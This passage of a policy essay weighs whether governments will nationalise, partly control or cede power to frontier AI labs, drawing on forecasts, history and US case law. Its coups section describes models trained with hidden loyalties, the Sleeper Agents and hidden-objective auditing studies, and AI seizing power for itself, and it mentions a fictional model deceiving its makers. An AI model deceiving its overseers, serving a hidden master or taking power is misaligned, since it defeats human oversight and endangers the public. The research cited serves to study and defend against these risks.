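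The public evidence of theft is weaker than that. *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (Moon, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. But the agencies described distillation, in which a company puts many questions to a rival's model and trains its own on the answers, which requires neither spies nor stolen weights. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the American ones, but that gap doesn't settle whether Chinese labs have stolen American methods. It also says the US has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power, so a Chinese lab that had stolen every American method could still be behind for lack of chips.

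He also argues that if superintelligence is a weapon, neither a chief executive nor a nonprofit board should control it. He says the laws, courts and customs that restrain the armed forces have lasted for centuries, while the labs' special governance arrangements collapsed the first time they were tested. (He was presumably thinking of OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, only for him to return within days.) The district court's ruling on the retaliation against Anthropic may lead readers to doubt that presidents would show more restraint than the labs' leaders.

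The last premise is about safety. Aschenbrenner expects AI to start improving itself very quickly, and thinks competing labs would then rush through the most dangerous year. In his view, only a government could make them all give up part of their lead to take precautions, and ordinary regulation is too slow when the situation changes every week.

He concludes from these premises that the leading labs will "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks), that Congress will appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and that a few hundred researchers will move to a secure site. He doesn't think this requires literal nationalisation. The labs might work for the Pentagon as Lockheed Martin does, or form a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government. He notes that even this would be more private than is usual for nuclear weapons, where the companies that make parts for a warhead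 may never possess a finished one.

Aschenbrenner expected officials in Washington to grow more worried around 2026 or 2027, after a first frightening demonstration such as AI that hacks critical systems on its own. That was a good guess. Anthropic withheld Mythos, Trump signed an order on testing models before release, and on 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, whose members include the vice president and the Treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). But in December 2026 the labs were still competitors and had not merged, and no secure site was ready for their researchers.

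Aschenbrenner answers that governments act late and then all at once. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb in 1939. The physicist Enrico Fermi then waited months for $6,000 of research money, an American committee ignored a British report that a bomb was inevitable, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. If Aschenbrenner is right about this pattern, the absence of a project today is weak evidence against his prediction, and nobody can show him to be wrong before about 2028.

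### Control lever by lever

In August 2024, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke proposed a different model, which they called soft nationalisation. They accept that national security will draw the government in, but they consider a single project unlikely. American policymakers tend to credit private competition for the country's lead and would fear losing it. Unlike nuclear research in 1941, the industry has tens of thousands of participants and more than $1 trillion of private funding. Google's AI work is so integrated with the rest of its business that the state could hardly take it over without damaging the rest. Officials could also get most of what they want much more easily with narrower powers.

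Cheng and Katzke sort these powers into thirteen groups, each ranging from light to heavy measures. Governments have tried most of these measures in other industries.

| Area | Light lever | Heavy lever | Precedent for the heavy lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Reports on a lab's activities | Officials stationed permanently inside the lab | Resident inspectors at nuclear power plants |
| Management | Government advisers | Government choice of top executives | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008 |
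| Research | Notice of large training runs | A ban on certain research | The pause in US funding of experiments that make viruses more dangerous |
| Customers | A list of major customers | A state agency as sole distributor | Federal management of uranium |
| Staff | Security clearances | Limits on foreign travel | Rules for Manhattan Project scientists |
| Ownership | A minority stake | Purchase of the whole company | The freight railway Conrail in 1976 |

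They illustrate the idea with hypothetical cases. In the mildest, China and Saudi Arabia lure researchers away with salaries in the tens of millions, and Washington restricts where key people may work and travel. In a harsher one, news of Chinese drone swarms leads Washington to demand security clearances, board seats and permits for the use of advanced chips. The government buys a company outright only in the most extreme case, that of a biotech start-up whose AI can design viruses to kill particular ethnic groups. Each crisis justifies a few more government powers, and officials rarely have a reason to give up the earlier ones.

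The model may be too broad. Companies in almost every industry file reports with the government and sell to it, but few people would call an office furniture supplier partly nationalised for doing so. If any contract or inspection counts as a step towards nationalisation, the prediction can hardly fail. It is more informative when applied to government control over decisions that companies ordinarily make for themselves, such as whom to employ or when to release a product.

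They also cited an estimate, now out of date, that Chinese models were 18 months behind. If the gap is now closer to six months, the security case for using more levers of government control is stronger. The case against a clumsy merger is stronger too, because a reorganisation that delayed the American labs by half a year could erase their lead.

### Stages and triggers

The Cairo Review describes an escalation in stages, whereas Cheng and Katzke do not say in what order the levers will come. The government first gains visibility through reports on large computing clusters, tests of models and notice of security incidents. In the second stage, conditional permission, officials have a say in who may use a model, whether the lab may release its weights, and how the lab handles dangerous cyber or biological abilities. In the third, operational integration, labs develop classified models in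 secure facilities, the armed forces depend on them, and the state directs some of the labs' computing capacity. Outright takeover becomes a serious option only in a crisis or if these measures disappoint the government.

The essay names four triggers that could push Washington as far as integration or beyond:

- A model crosses a widely recognised threshold, for instance by finding unknown software flaws or making it much easier to engineer a pathogen. It matters more if the lab itself admits that general release is unsafe.
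- Officials lose visibility, because they learn of a major training run or a leap in ability too late.
- The armed forces come to depend on frontier models for cyber operations, targeting or logistics, and then insist on assured access and a right to override the supplier.
- A foreign shock arrives, such as a Chinese breakthrough or proof that a rival has joined frontier models to its weapons.

Mythos was an early version of the first trigger, according to the essay. If the reports about the NSA are accurate, the military-dependence trigger had also partly occurred. The stages did not happen in order, though. The temporary restriction on Fable 5 belongs to the second stage, but it came while pre-release testing of models was still voluntary. By then, Anthropic's engineers were already working inside an intelligence agency, which belongs to the third stage. The scheme is therefore more useful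 as a list of kinds of control than as a timetable.

The Cairo Review expects further government control to come more from improvised responses to crises than from legislation. During the Fable 5 dispute, nobody had clear authority to decide whether the model should stay on sale, and the essay argues that such gaps usually lead to new government powers once people notice them. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn does mention "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, but the essay interprets this as contingency planning rather than imminent policy.

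### A theft in a story

The scenario *AI 2027*, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published with four co-authors in April 2025, shows how such triggers might combine. Early in 2027 a fictional American lab called OpenBrain demonstrates its newest model to the government. Officials discuss nationalising the company but decide to wait. Chinese spies then steal the weights, and the White House puts military and intelligence staff on the company's security team. Months later a whistleblower reveals that a more advanced model may be deceiving its makers, and officials join the managers on a committee that oversees the company. In one of the two endings, the president uses the Defense Production Act to move most of the rival labs' computing power to OpenBrain.

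These events are fictional, so they are not evidence that a real government would behave this way. The story does show one way the state could gain a great deal of control over a lab without buying a share, because the theft gives it a reason to enter the lab. It also raises the problem that officials who control a lab may still not control its AI, which Aschenbrenner's chain of command does not solve. When Rodriguez interviewed Kokotajlo in September 2025, the two discussed a world in which a handful of superintelligent systems effectively run the armies and decide what information people see.

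### What Altman, Karp and Sacks said in 2026

Some of the people with most to lose from nationalisation discuss it openly. In March 2026 Altman said he had long thought it might be better if governments built AGI, but that this did not look "super likely on the current trajectory", Futurism reported. He was also promoting a milder form of public ownership. He first proposed a government stake to Trump in early 2025, well over a year before Senator Sanders proposed his bill, according to NOTUS, as cited in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026).

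Alex Karp of Palantir is far more certain. The Next Web's *Palantir’s Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%* (2026) reports that in June he predicted full nationalisation within two years and said the half share Sanders wanted would come to look moderate. Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026) reports that he had been warning other executives for six months. Karp's reasoning differs from Aschenbrenner's. He worries that voters hear companies boast that AI let them dismiss two-thirds of their staff, and conclude that somebody should take the technology away from those companies. His earlier warning against spurning the military also suited Palantir's business.

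David Sacks, who had left the White House by then, opposed nationalisation, writing that it would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" he said was already under way. He argued that a central government AI would be more dangerous than the central bank digital currency many conservatives fear, because whoever ran it could watch citizens, rewrite history and grant benefits only to people who behaved as the state wished. He blamed Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei for frightening the public with talk of lost jobs, and joked that he could almost support the Sanders bill as a tax on their stupidity.

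Yet Sacks shares much of Aschenbrenner's view of the race. 80,000 Hours quotes Sacks as saying that the US is only six to nine months ahead of China and that every month counts. Aschenbrenner sees a narrow lead as a reason for the state to take charge, while Sacks thinks winning the race by building a Chinese-style system of social control would gain a country nothing.

### One Western project or several?

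In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine what centralising AGI development would change. They use "centralisation" to mean that only one project does pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, because the government has merged the others into it or shut them down. They call the overall effect very unclear, but their tentative best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good.

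A single project would end the race between American labs, although its own teams might still compete, and regulators could slow several labs down without merging them. Competition can also help safety, since rivals look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to seem responsible. The effect on the race with China could go either way. Pooling all the chips might lengthen the American lead and leave time for a pause before the most dangerous step. But China might pool its own labs in reply, bureaucracy might cancel out the gain, and politicians who had promoted the project as a race would find it hard to order a stop.

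Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no competitor with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct, and no commercial pressure to sell its best models to others. It would also be closer to the president, who can pay more attention to one lab than to five. A small group could then more easily build hidden loyalties into the models, or even stage a coup. Congress could write safeguards into the project, such as letting many companies adapt and sell its models. But a project with enough power could ignore those safeguards, whereas a company with rivals has to keep selling or go out of business. Aschenbrenner trusts the constitution to restrain the people in command, but Hadshar and Davidson doubt that it would if one organisation held all the most advanced AI.

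A merged project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them. It would also be a more valuable target, so spies might go after it earlier and harder. The two authors see no reason in principle why the government could not protect several labs, though they admit they are not security experts.

The most developed reply comes from a commenter in the online discussion of *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, who compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn. Some balls are AI systems that will turn against people, and a single one could cause a catastrophe, because destroying is easier than protecting. If each project independently has a 10% chance of building such a system, the risk is 10% with one project and 41% with five (1 − 0.9⁵). The commenter therefore wants as few projects as possible, all under tight control, and adds that regulation strict enough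 to make several labs safe would amount to centralisation anyway.

The authors answered that one successful project might make the others safer. A lab that found a reliable way to keep AI under human control could share it or prove to the others that their methods were dangerous. If each of five labs had a 40% chance of finding the solution, again independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 92%, compared with 40% for a single project. The reader granted that a shared solution would probably make a large difference but doubted that a company would give such valuable knowledge to its competitors.

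Both calculations wrongly treat the labs as independent. The labs use similar methods and hire each other's staff, so they may well succeed or fail together, in which case the number of projects matters less than either side supposes. The remaining disagreement is over whether a good AI could stop a bad one. One author thought it probably could at current levels of ability and for the next few years, but that this might reverse once AI could design weapons that could end the world.

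Hadshar and Davidson also deny that a merger is inevitable. They argue that rising costs will reduce the number of labs, but that there is room for a second lab as long as the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it. If one lab threatened to pull far ahead of the others, the government could make it sell cheap access to its models, or the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power. An administration that wants close involvement can sign defence contracts without a merger. A later Forethought note, *An international project to develop AGI*, considers a project run jointly by several countries and drafts a treaty for it. Aschenbrenner had suggested something similar, modelled on the secret wartime pact under which Britain and the United States shared their work on the atomic bomb.

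### How China steers its labs

Private companies, including giants such as Alibaba and ByteDance and start-ups such as DeepSeek, build China's frontier models. The state has little need to own these companies because it has so many other ways to direct them. They must register their models with regulators and submit to cybersecurity reviews. Officials decide who gets state-funded computing power, state-owned enterprises act as partners and customers, and the party gives informal guidance that companies would be unwise to ignore. Many people in Washington assume that Beijing could nationalise its labs overnight, which the Cairo Review calls partly true and mostly misleading.

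Beijing also has reasons to hold back from taking control. A lab needs engineers who could work elsewhere, commercial customers and freedom to experiment, and it might lose all three if it answered to a ministry. A 2025 law reaffirmed the place of private companies in the economy. The state has instead been setting up support and oversight around the labs. Its current five-year plan provides for public purchases and leasing of computing power, model testing and national risk monitoring. The essay relies heavily on such official documents, which are better evidence of what Beijing intends than of how far the labs comply.

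The essay lists conditions under which Beijing might go further. Several resemble the American triggers: a serious accident, a war or blockade over Taiwan, or an American breakthrough. Others are more specific to China, such as a lab becoming indispensable but still resisting instructions, or moving its computing to foreign data centres. Even then, the essay predicts tighter licences, compulsory access for officials and more party involvement in the company before any seizure of shares.

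The two governments may also be pushing each other toward more control of their labs. The essay says that Chinese analysts took both the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic and the presence of the engineers at the NSA as proof that American labs serve the state. According to the essay, there is no known evidence that Chinese labs are as deeply involved with their own armed forces. American analysts often treat Chinese labs as effectively nationalised. Each government can then cite the other as the foreign shock that justifies more control at home.

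China shows that a state can control AI companies without owning them, but its method would be hard to copy in the United States. It works partly because a Chinese company has little hope of defeating the Communist Party in court, whereas Anthropic sued the US government and won at least one ruling. An American president who wanted the same degree of control would need statutes, contracts or the labs' consent, and might find a block of voting shares the simplest way to get that control.

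## The case that labs will come to exercise state power themselves

A government that depends on a lab may also lose power to it. If officials cannot do without a company's model and cannot judge its work, they may let the company make decisions they used to make themselves. Higdon thinks this has already happened in intelligence and military affairs. No lab collects taxes, commands troops or makes law, so the claim is about a gradual shift, and people disagree over how far it has gone.

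### How power could pass to a lab

The shift would begin when the state needs a capability that only one or two labs can supply. Officials would no longer do that kind of work themselves, so they would lose the expertise to judge the lab's work. Eventually the lab, perhaps without meaning to, would make decisions that officials used to make.

Suppose that a banking regulator employs 200 examiners to look for fraud and starts using a lab's model to choose which accounts they inspect. At first the examiners check the model's choices against their own. The model's choices turn up more fraud, so the regulator stops filling vacancies, and ten years later it has 20 examiners who have never picked a case unaided. Then the lab releases a new version that selects fewer accounts at small banks, which means an engineer at the lab has changed the regulator's enforcement policy. The regulator can still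 cancel the contract, but it would first have to rebuild its staff.

A lab gains this kind of power when its product makes judgements that its customer cannot check. Dependence alone is not enough. Governments also depend on electricity, but utilities do not decide whom the police investigate, and any official can tell whether the supply is working. A second supplier or a few experts of its own would help the regulator, although it would have to hire the experts away from the labs.

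The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic was partly about who makes such judgements. The Cairo Review reports that the company refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. A military customer can object that a supplier should not veto lawful policy, and the company can answer that any business may turn down a job. Its refusal amounts to a veto only if nobody else can do the work, and in 2026 OpenAI was expanding its own government business. Anthropic's conditions therefore limited what the Pentagon could buy from it more than what the Pentagon could do, though the NSA's reported use of Mythos suggests that rival models were not perfect substitutes.

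Labs may have to share any power they gain with the cloud companies that host their models. The Cairo Review expects these companies to become "quasi-regulators", since a lab can hardly release a model if the owner of the computers objects.

### The East India Company

The East India Company is the best-known example of a business that turned into a government. In 1600 Elizabeth I gave a group of London merchants a charter granting them a monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. Later charters allowed the Company to hold territory, coin money, raise troops, try offenders and make war. For its first century and a half it was mainly a trading business with fortified ports. Then its army defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. By the early nineteenth century it had around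 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian.

Even with the taxes, the Company could not pay what it owed the government after military costs rose, a famine devastated Bengal in 1769 and 1770, and a banking crisis struck London in 1772. In 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million and capped its dividends. The Regulating Act of the same year created a governor-general in Bengal with a council of four, provided for a royal court in Calcutta, and required the directors to show ministers the letters they received from India about revenue, administration and war.

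Leicht describes the rescue as subsidies and protective laws, but it also began the state's slow takeover of the Company. In 1784 Parliament put a government board in charge of the Company's political and military affairs. It ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and all of its trading in 1833, which left a private corporation whose only business was governing India for the Crown. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the Government of India Act of 1858 transferred the Company's territories and armies to the Crown, 85 years after the rescue.

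The East India Company resembled an AI lab mostly in knowing more about its work than the government did. A letter from Calcutta took around half a year to reach London, and the people who understood Bengal worked for the Company or had made their fortunes there. Some of them bought seats in Parliament. Ministers had to pass a law before they could require the Company to show them its letters. An agency that relies on a lab's own test reports to learn what a model can do is in a similar position.

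The comparison fails in other respects. The Company taxed people who could not refuse and sent soldiers against those who resisted, whereas a lab's customers can cancel their subscriptions. Its powers came from a royal charter, which no lab has. The labs have no territory or army. They need chips that other companies make, electricity that a utility can cut off, and courts to enforce their contracts and protect their trade secrets. American officials with a judge's order can also reach an American data centre within hours.

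Yet Parliament, too, could have ended the East India Company's rule decades earlier by declining to renew its charter. It kept the charter in force partly because it had no other administration ready to run India. A government that could quickly close a lab may likewise hesitate if it has nothing else ready to do the lab's work.

### Who could use Mythos

In early April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use Mythos to find flaws in their software before attackers got similar tools. *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing for cyber defence* (Williams, IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and six other launch partners, and reports that Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. According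 to Anthropic, quoted in ITPro's *Project Glasswing*, Mythos found a 16-year-old flaw in widely used video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June. The company was then admitting about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, if they met its security requirements. They qualified because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also thought hundreds of thousands of organisations would eventually need such tools, so at best about one in a thousand had access.

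Governments normally decide which organisations a society most needs to protect. A 2013 executive order told the secretary of homeland security to identify infrastructure where a cyberattack could have catastrophic effects on public safety, the economy or national security. Anthropic's criterion for admitting organisations to its programme is almost the same. The order lets a facility's owner ask the secretary to reconsider, but Anthropic announced no appeal for organisations it turned down. A bank outside the programme had to wait while JPMorganChase searched its own systems. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were both launch partners and investors in Anthropic. Any sensible list would include them because they maintain so much of the world's software, but an official with money in a company on such a list would normally have to step aside.

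There is also a good case that this was ordinary business. Companies often test products with selected customers, and responsible ones limit who can buy dangerous ones. The organisations left out kept whatever defences they already had. Anthropic worked with the US government and the security industry before choosing the second group, and it expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Soon afterwards, the government temporarily restricted Fable 5, which showed that officials could overrule the company.

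On balance, Project Glasswing was private rationing of something the public needed. It would look more like government if Anthropic's lead lasted for years and officials adopted its list because they could not draw up a better one.

Some of the labs' standing rules can also be compared to a state's. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out levels of cyber, biological and self-improvement capability that trigger stronger controls, and The Cairo Review argues that such rules bring corporate and state governance much closer together. But a company can rewrite its framework overnight, whereas an American agency normally has to publish a draft regulation, take comments and defend the result in court.

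### Reports on hackers and a briefing at the UN

Labs also publish reports on foreign states that misuse their models. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about thirty organisations, with AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. The company closed the accounts, warned the targets and informed the authorities. OpenAI has published similar reports since 2024.

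Private security firms have for years named the hostile states behind cyberattacks, though this sounds like the work of an intelligence service. In 2013 the American company Mandiant traced a long series of break-ins to a unit of the Chinese army. A year later the Justice Department charged five of the unit's officers, which Mandiant had no power to do. Removing hackers from its own service is likewise ordinary business for a lab.

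The reports also have a political use. The Cairo Review criticises Anthropic's public arguments for conflating two claims, that advanced AI needs strong safety rules and that American labs should keep a decisive lead over China. A report of Chinese hackers misusing an American model supports both. Only the lab holds the full record of what the hackers typed, and several security researchers criticised the November 2025 report because it gave them no technical traces to check it against. If a government imposed sanctions based on such a report without being able to verify it, the lab would in effect have made a foreign policy decision.

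On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI, the Associated Press reported. Companies rarely appear there, but the Council's rules allow it to invite anyone it considers competent to supply information, and its guests have no vote. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had briefed it in July 2023. The September briefing was expert testimony, and also lobbying, since both men run companies that any resulting rules would bind. It was not an exercise of state power, because the Council's members remained free to ignore the advice.

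### AI and the seizure of power

A few people might also use AI to take power deliberately. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that seizing a state has always required many people's help. Soldiers have to follow the plotters' orders and officials have to keep working for them, and either group may refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove that obstacle. The paper considers presidents and generals as well as the heads of labs, and describes three ways the danger could grow.

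- **AI workers loyal to a few leaders.** A lab's chief executive who replaces most of the researchers with AI no longer has colleagues who might object, resign or talk to a journalist. A president who replaces soldiers and civil servants gains the same freedom.
- **Hidden loyalties.** Someone inside a lab could train a model to serve him secretly and behave normally in tests. If that model then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and eventually to military systems. Not every system would need it, because a few battalions have been enough for some past coups.
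- **Exclusive access.** A small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan strategy, break into networks or design weapons while everybody else worked with something weaker.

Experiments give some support to the idea of hidden loyalties. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) gave a model a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded with access to the weights and training data, and the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. Both studies used fairly simple aims that the researchers planted themselves, so they do not show that anyone could build a model able to plot for years.

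Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want labs to write rules that forbid their models to help with a coup, and to let several independent groups test whether the models obey. They want outside auditors to examine the models, training data and code for hidden loyalties, and security measures that hold even against the lab's own senior executives. They also want labs to tell several independent institutions what their models can do, and to give those institutions access to the same abilities. They recommend that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier, let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup, and build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive.

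A rule against helping with coups works only if the model can recognise one. After a disputed election, two people may each claim to be the lawful president. A model told to obey the law would have to choose between them or refuse both, and refusing might decide who takes power if the army could not operate without the model. Thousands of human officers would each make this choice separately, but every copy of a model is likely to make the same one.

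Some of the safeguards also conflict with keeping models secure. The auditing experiment suggests that outsiders need a model's weights to find a hidden aim, but each outsider who gets the weights could steal them. Sharing powerful abilities also puts them within reach of more attackers. Project Glasswing partly addresses this problem, because it gave about 200 organisations access to the model without putting it on public sale. But the lab chose all of them, so they were less independent of it than the proposal requires.

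A more basic objection is that such a coup would require both force and AI far more capable than anything available in 2026. A model cannot take power by force unless somebody has already given it control of weapons. If this is right, the armed forces' purchasing rules would do more to prevent a coup than the labs' internal rules. The objection is weaker for a coup led by a president or a general, who may already command the weapons and need AI only to replace the people who might disobey.

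In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, participants debated how a human coup would affect the separate risk that AI seizes power for itself. If AI captured a country for someone and then handed it over, that would be evidence that AI follows instructions. But one participant thought the attempt would give disloyal systems a chance to take power for themselves, because the plotters would have to trust their AI to carry out the coup and could not easily use other people to supervise it.

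### When American courts treat a company as the state

If a lab took over some of a government's work, the people affected would mostly not have the same rights against it as they have against the government, because the constitutional guarantees of free speech and fair procedure bind a private company only where a court finds that it acts as the state.

*Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) shows how rarely courts treat a private organisation as a state actor. New York City had chosen a private nonprofit, MNN, to run the cable television channels that state law reserves for the public. Two producers made a film that criticised MNN, which broadcast it and later suspended them from its services. They sued under the First Amendment and lost five to four in the Supreme Court.

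The majority said a private body can count as the state in several situations, including when it performs a function that governments have traditionally and exclusively performed, when the government compels its action, or when the two act jointly. Very few functions pass the first test. Running elections and running a company town do, but supplying electricity, administering insurance payments and defending poor people in criminal trials do not. A government licence, contract or monopoly is not enough by itself, and neither is heavy regulation. Justice Sotomayor dissented, arguing that the city had appointed MNN to run a public forum and could not escape its constitutional duties by delegating them.

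A lab that trains models or searches software for flaws would clearly fail the public-function test, since private firms have done such work for decades. A lab that ran a county's elections would probably pass. Services that the government owes to particular people fall between these cases. In *West v. Atkins* (1988), the Court treated a private doctor working under contract in a state prison as a state actor, because the state had a duty to provide prisoners with medical care. A lab whose model made the same treatment decisions might also count as a state actor.

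Compulsion and joint action usually make a company answerable under the Constitution only for the specific decision involved. If an agency ordered a lab to close a journalist's account, the journalist could argue that the government had done it. If the lab closed the account on its own initiative, she would have no First Amendment claim, no matter how much of the lab's revenue came from the Pentagon.

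### A minority stake and a government-appointed board

In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court considered whether Amtrak itself was part of the government, in which case the First Amendment would apply to everything it did. The president directly appointed six of the eight Amtrak directors who came from outside the company. The Court contrasted this with the second Bank of the United States, in which the government held 20% of the stock and named 5 of 25 directors. It also distinguished Amtrak from a company under temporary government control, as might happen when a private company's stock comes into federal ownership.

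Applied to AI labs, the *Lebron* conditions give roughly the following results.

| Arrangement | Did a special law create it for public ends? | Can the government permanently appoint most directors? | Part of the government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing lab with a 5% federal stake | No | No | No |
| Existing lab under the Sanders plan, with half the shares and half the board in public hands | No | No, only half | Probably not |
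| Existing lab that a federal conservator runs during a crisis | No | No, if the law treats the control as temporary | Probably not |
| Existing lab that the government has bought, with a board it appoints | No, unless Congress gives it a new charter | Perhaps | Uncertain |
| New AI corporation that Congress founds, with most directors chosen by the president | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Courts have addressed federal conservatorship in the long litigation over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In *Montilla v. Federal National Mortgage Ass'n* (2021), homeowners argued that the companies had violated their right to due process by foreclosing without a court hearing. According to the law firm Orrick (2021), the First Circuit held that the federal conservator had "stepped into the shoes" of two private companies, and that nearly 13 years in charge did not make its control permanent. An earlier decision, quoted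 in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fannie Mae Is Not a Government Actor for Constitutional Purposes*, held that control could be temporary even though nobody had set an end date.

The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Housing Finance Agency in Opposition* asked the Supreme Court not to review a ruling that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were private actors. A law review comment, *Are Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac State Actors?*, argues that the Constitution should bind the companies because the government controls them indefinitely or, failing that, because it is so entwined with them. Courts have mostly disagreed. A government could therefore take over a failing lab, choose its managers for more than a decade, and owe the lab's users no more free-speech rights than its private owners did. Congress could close this gap most easily in the statute that authorised the takeover.

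The courts also restrict how much rule-making power Congress can hand to a private company. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with a majority of miners, set hours and wages for the whole industry. In 2025 it allowed a private company to help calculate what telephone companies pay into a federal fund, because the Federal Communications Commission kept the final say. Under these rulings a lab could draft safety standards for its competitors as long as an agency approved them. But if the agency no longer had experts who could judge the draft, its approval would be a formality and the lab would be writing the rules.

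## The case that labs will and should stay private

Critics of state control argue that labs do good work only as ordinary businesses, and that the law, the staff and the competition would frustrate any takeover. They are answering people who expect the state to rescue the labs, seize them or lose power to them, all of whom assume that a frontier lab is too important to remain an ordinary business. The critics' case is strong against outright state ownership but weaker against officials who control labs without owning them.

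### Thierer's objection to hard and soft control

In a June 2026 essay for the free-market R Street Institute, senior fellow Adam Thierer argues that "hard" and "soft" nationalisation rest on the same mistaken premise, that AI is too important to leave to competing companies. By "hard" nationalisation he means outright government ownership, and by "soft" he means only equity stakes and profit-sharing deals, a much narrower use of the word than Cheng and Katzke's. Nobody knows in advance which technical approach will work, and in his view competition is how an industry finds out. When the government owns part of a lab, officials must decide which companies deserve support and which uses of AI are acceptable, and the companies then spend their effort on pleasing those officials.

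Much of his historical evidence concerns regulators. The economist Alfred Kahn observed in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance is under constant pressure to protect the companies it regulates, because it relies on them to deliver the service. President Carter later appointed Kahn to run the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares. Kahn decided that the agency could not be freed from the airlines' influence, and worked with Congress to abolish it.

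Thierer also cites recent examples of government pressure on companies. The Trump administration used its golden share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, threatened broadcasters' licences because he disliked their coverage of the Iran war. Thierer fears that a government with shares in a lab would put similar pressure on the lab over its models' answers.

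The Civil Aeronautics Board owned no airlines, however, and Carr's commission owns no television stations, so these examples count against close regulation at least as much as against public ownership. Yet Thierer would deal with AI's problems through broad taxes and generally applicable regulations. U.S. Steel is a better example for him, although workers at the Illinois plant may think the golden share worked as intended.

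Thierer has opponents in both parties. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* quotes Trump as saying in June that he and Bernie Sanders had "certain things that aren't that far apart" on economics. In the R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration's proposed stake in OpenAI*, Thierer called the proposed 5% stake a troubling move.

### The government's year in the telephone business

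A closer precedent is the federal government's control of every telephone and telegraph company in the United States from August 1918 to July 1919. Thierer studied it in *Unnatural Monopoly* (1994), his history of the American telephone industry. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) gives the fullest account.

Albert Burleson, the postmaster general, had wanted the Post Office to run the telephones since at least 1913. During the First World War he gave Congress new arguments, saying that government control would keep spies off the wires and protect military secrets, and that a strike could paralyse communications. The House passed the resolution authorising government control by 222 votes to 4. President Wilson had given assurances that he would use the power only if telegraph workers went on strike. He signed the resolution on 16 July, 19 days after its introduction, and used the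 power six days later.

The Post Office had nobody who could run a telephone network, so Burleson told the companies' managers to carry on. He later handed operations to a board made up entirely of industry executives. Shareholders kept their shares. Under a contract with AT&T, the dominant company, the government maintained the $8-a-share dividend, paid the taxes and covered any losses.

Burleson thought competition between telephone companies was wasteful. He ordered rivals to complete their planned mergers and approved 34 consolidations. When the owner of a transatlantic cable company refused to combine operations with Western Union, Burleson removed him and his board from the company's management. He also introduced a charge for new connections, which AT&T had long wanted, and raised long-distance rates by about 20%. Telephone operators in New England went on strike in April 1919. According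 to Purple Motes' *government takeover of all telephone systems* (2010), telegraph companies at first refused to transmit a newspaper article that sharply criticised Burleson, and people took this as a sign of government censorship.

By the summer of 1919 the companies, the unions and the state regulators all wanted government control to end, and Congress ended it at midnight on 31 July. Sources disagree about the cost. Thierer says the government paid AT&T $13 million for losses that were not evident. Janson and Yoo report a substantial loss and say AT&T forgave $4 million of the $13 million it was owed, which fits the $9.2 million payment Purple Motes cites from Post Office records.

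The episode supports Thierer's claims that the government deliberately reduced competition and that the largest company benefited from government control. AT&T's market share rose from below half in 1907 to 80% by 1934, though one year of government control can explain only part of that. The public's anger about prices is weaker evidence, because private managers would have wanted higher rates too. AT&T put the total increase at about 12% of its revenue, while consumer prices rose by roughly 37% between mid-1917 and mid-1919.

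Janson and Yoo conclude that governments run networks best when the technology is stable, the risks are well defined, little new investment is needed and the public has realistic expectations. Frontier AI meets none of these conditions. The Manhattan Project is a counterexample, since scientists under state direction made rapid progress in a new field, but unlike today's AI labs it had only one product and one customer and was not expected to make commercial sales.

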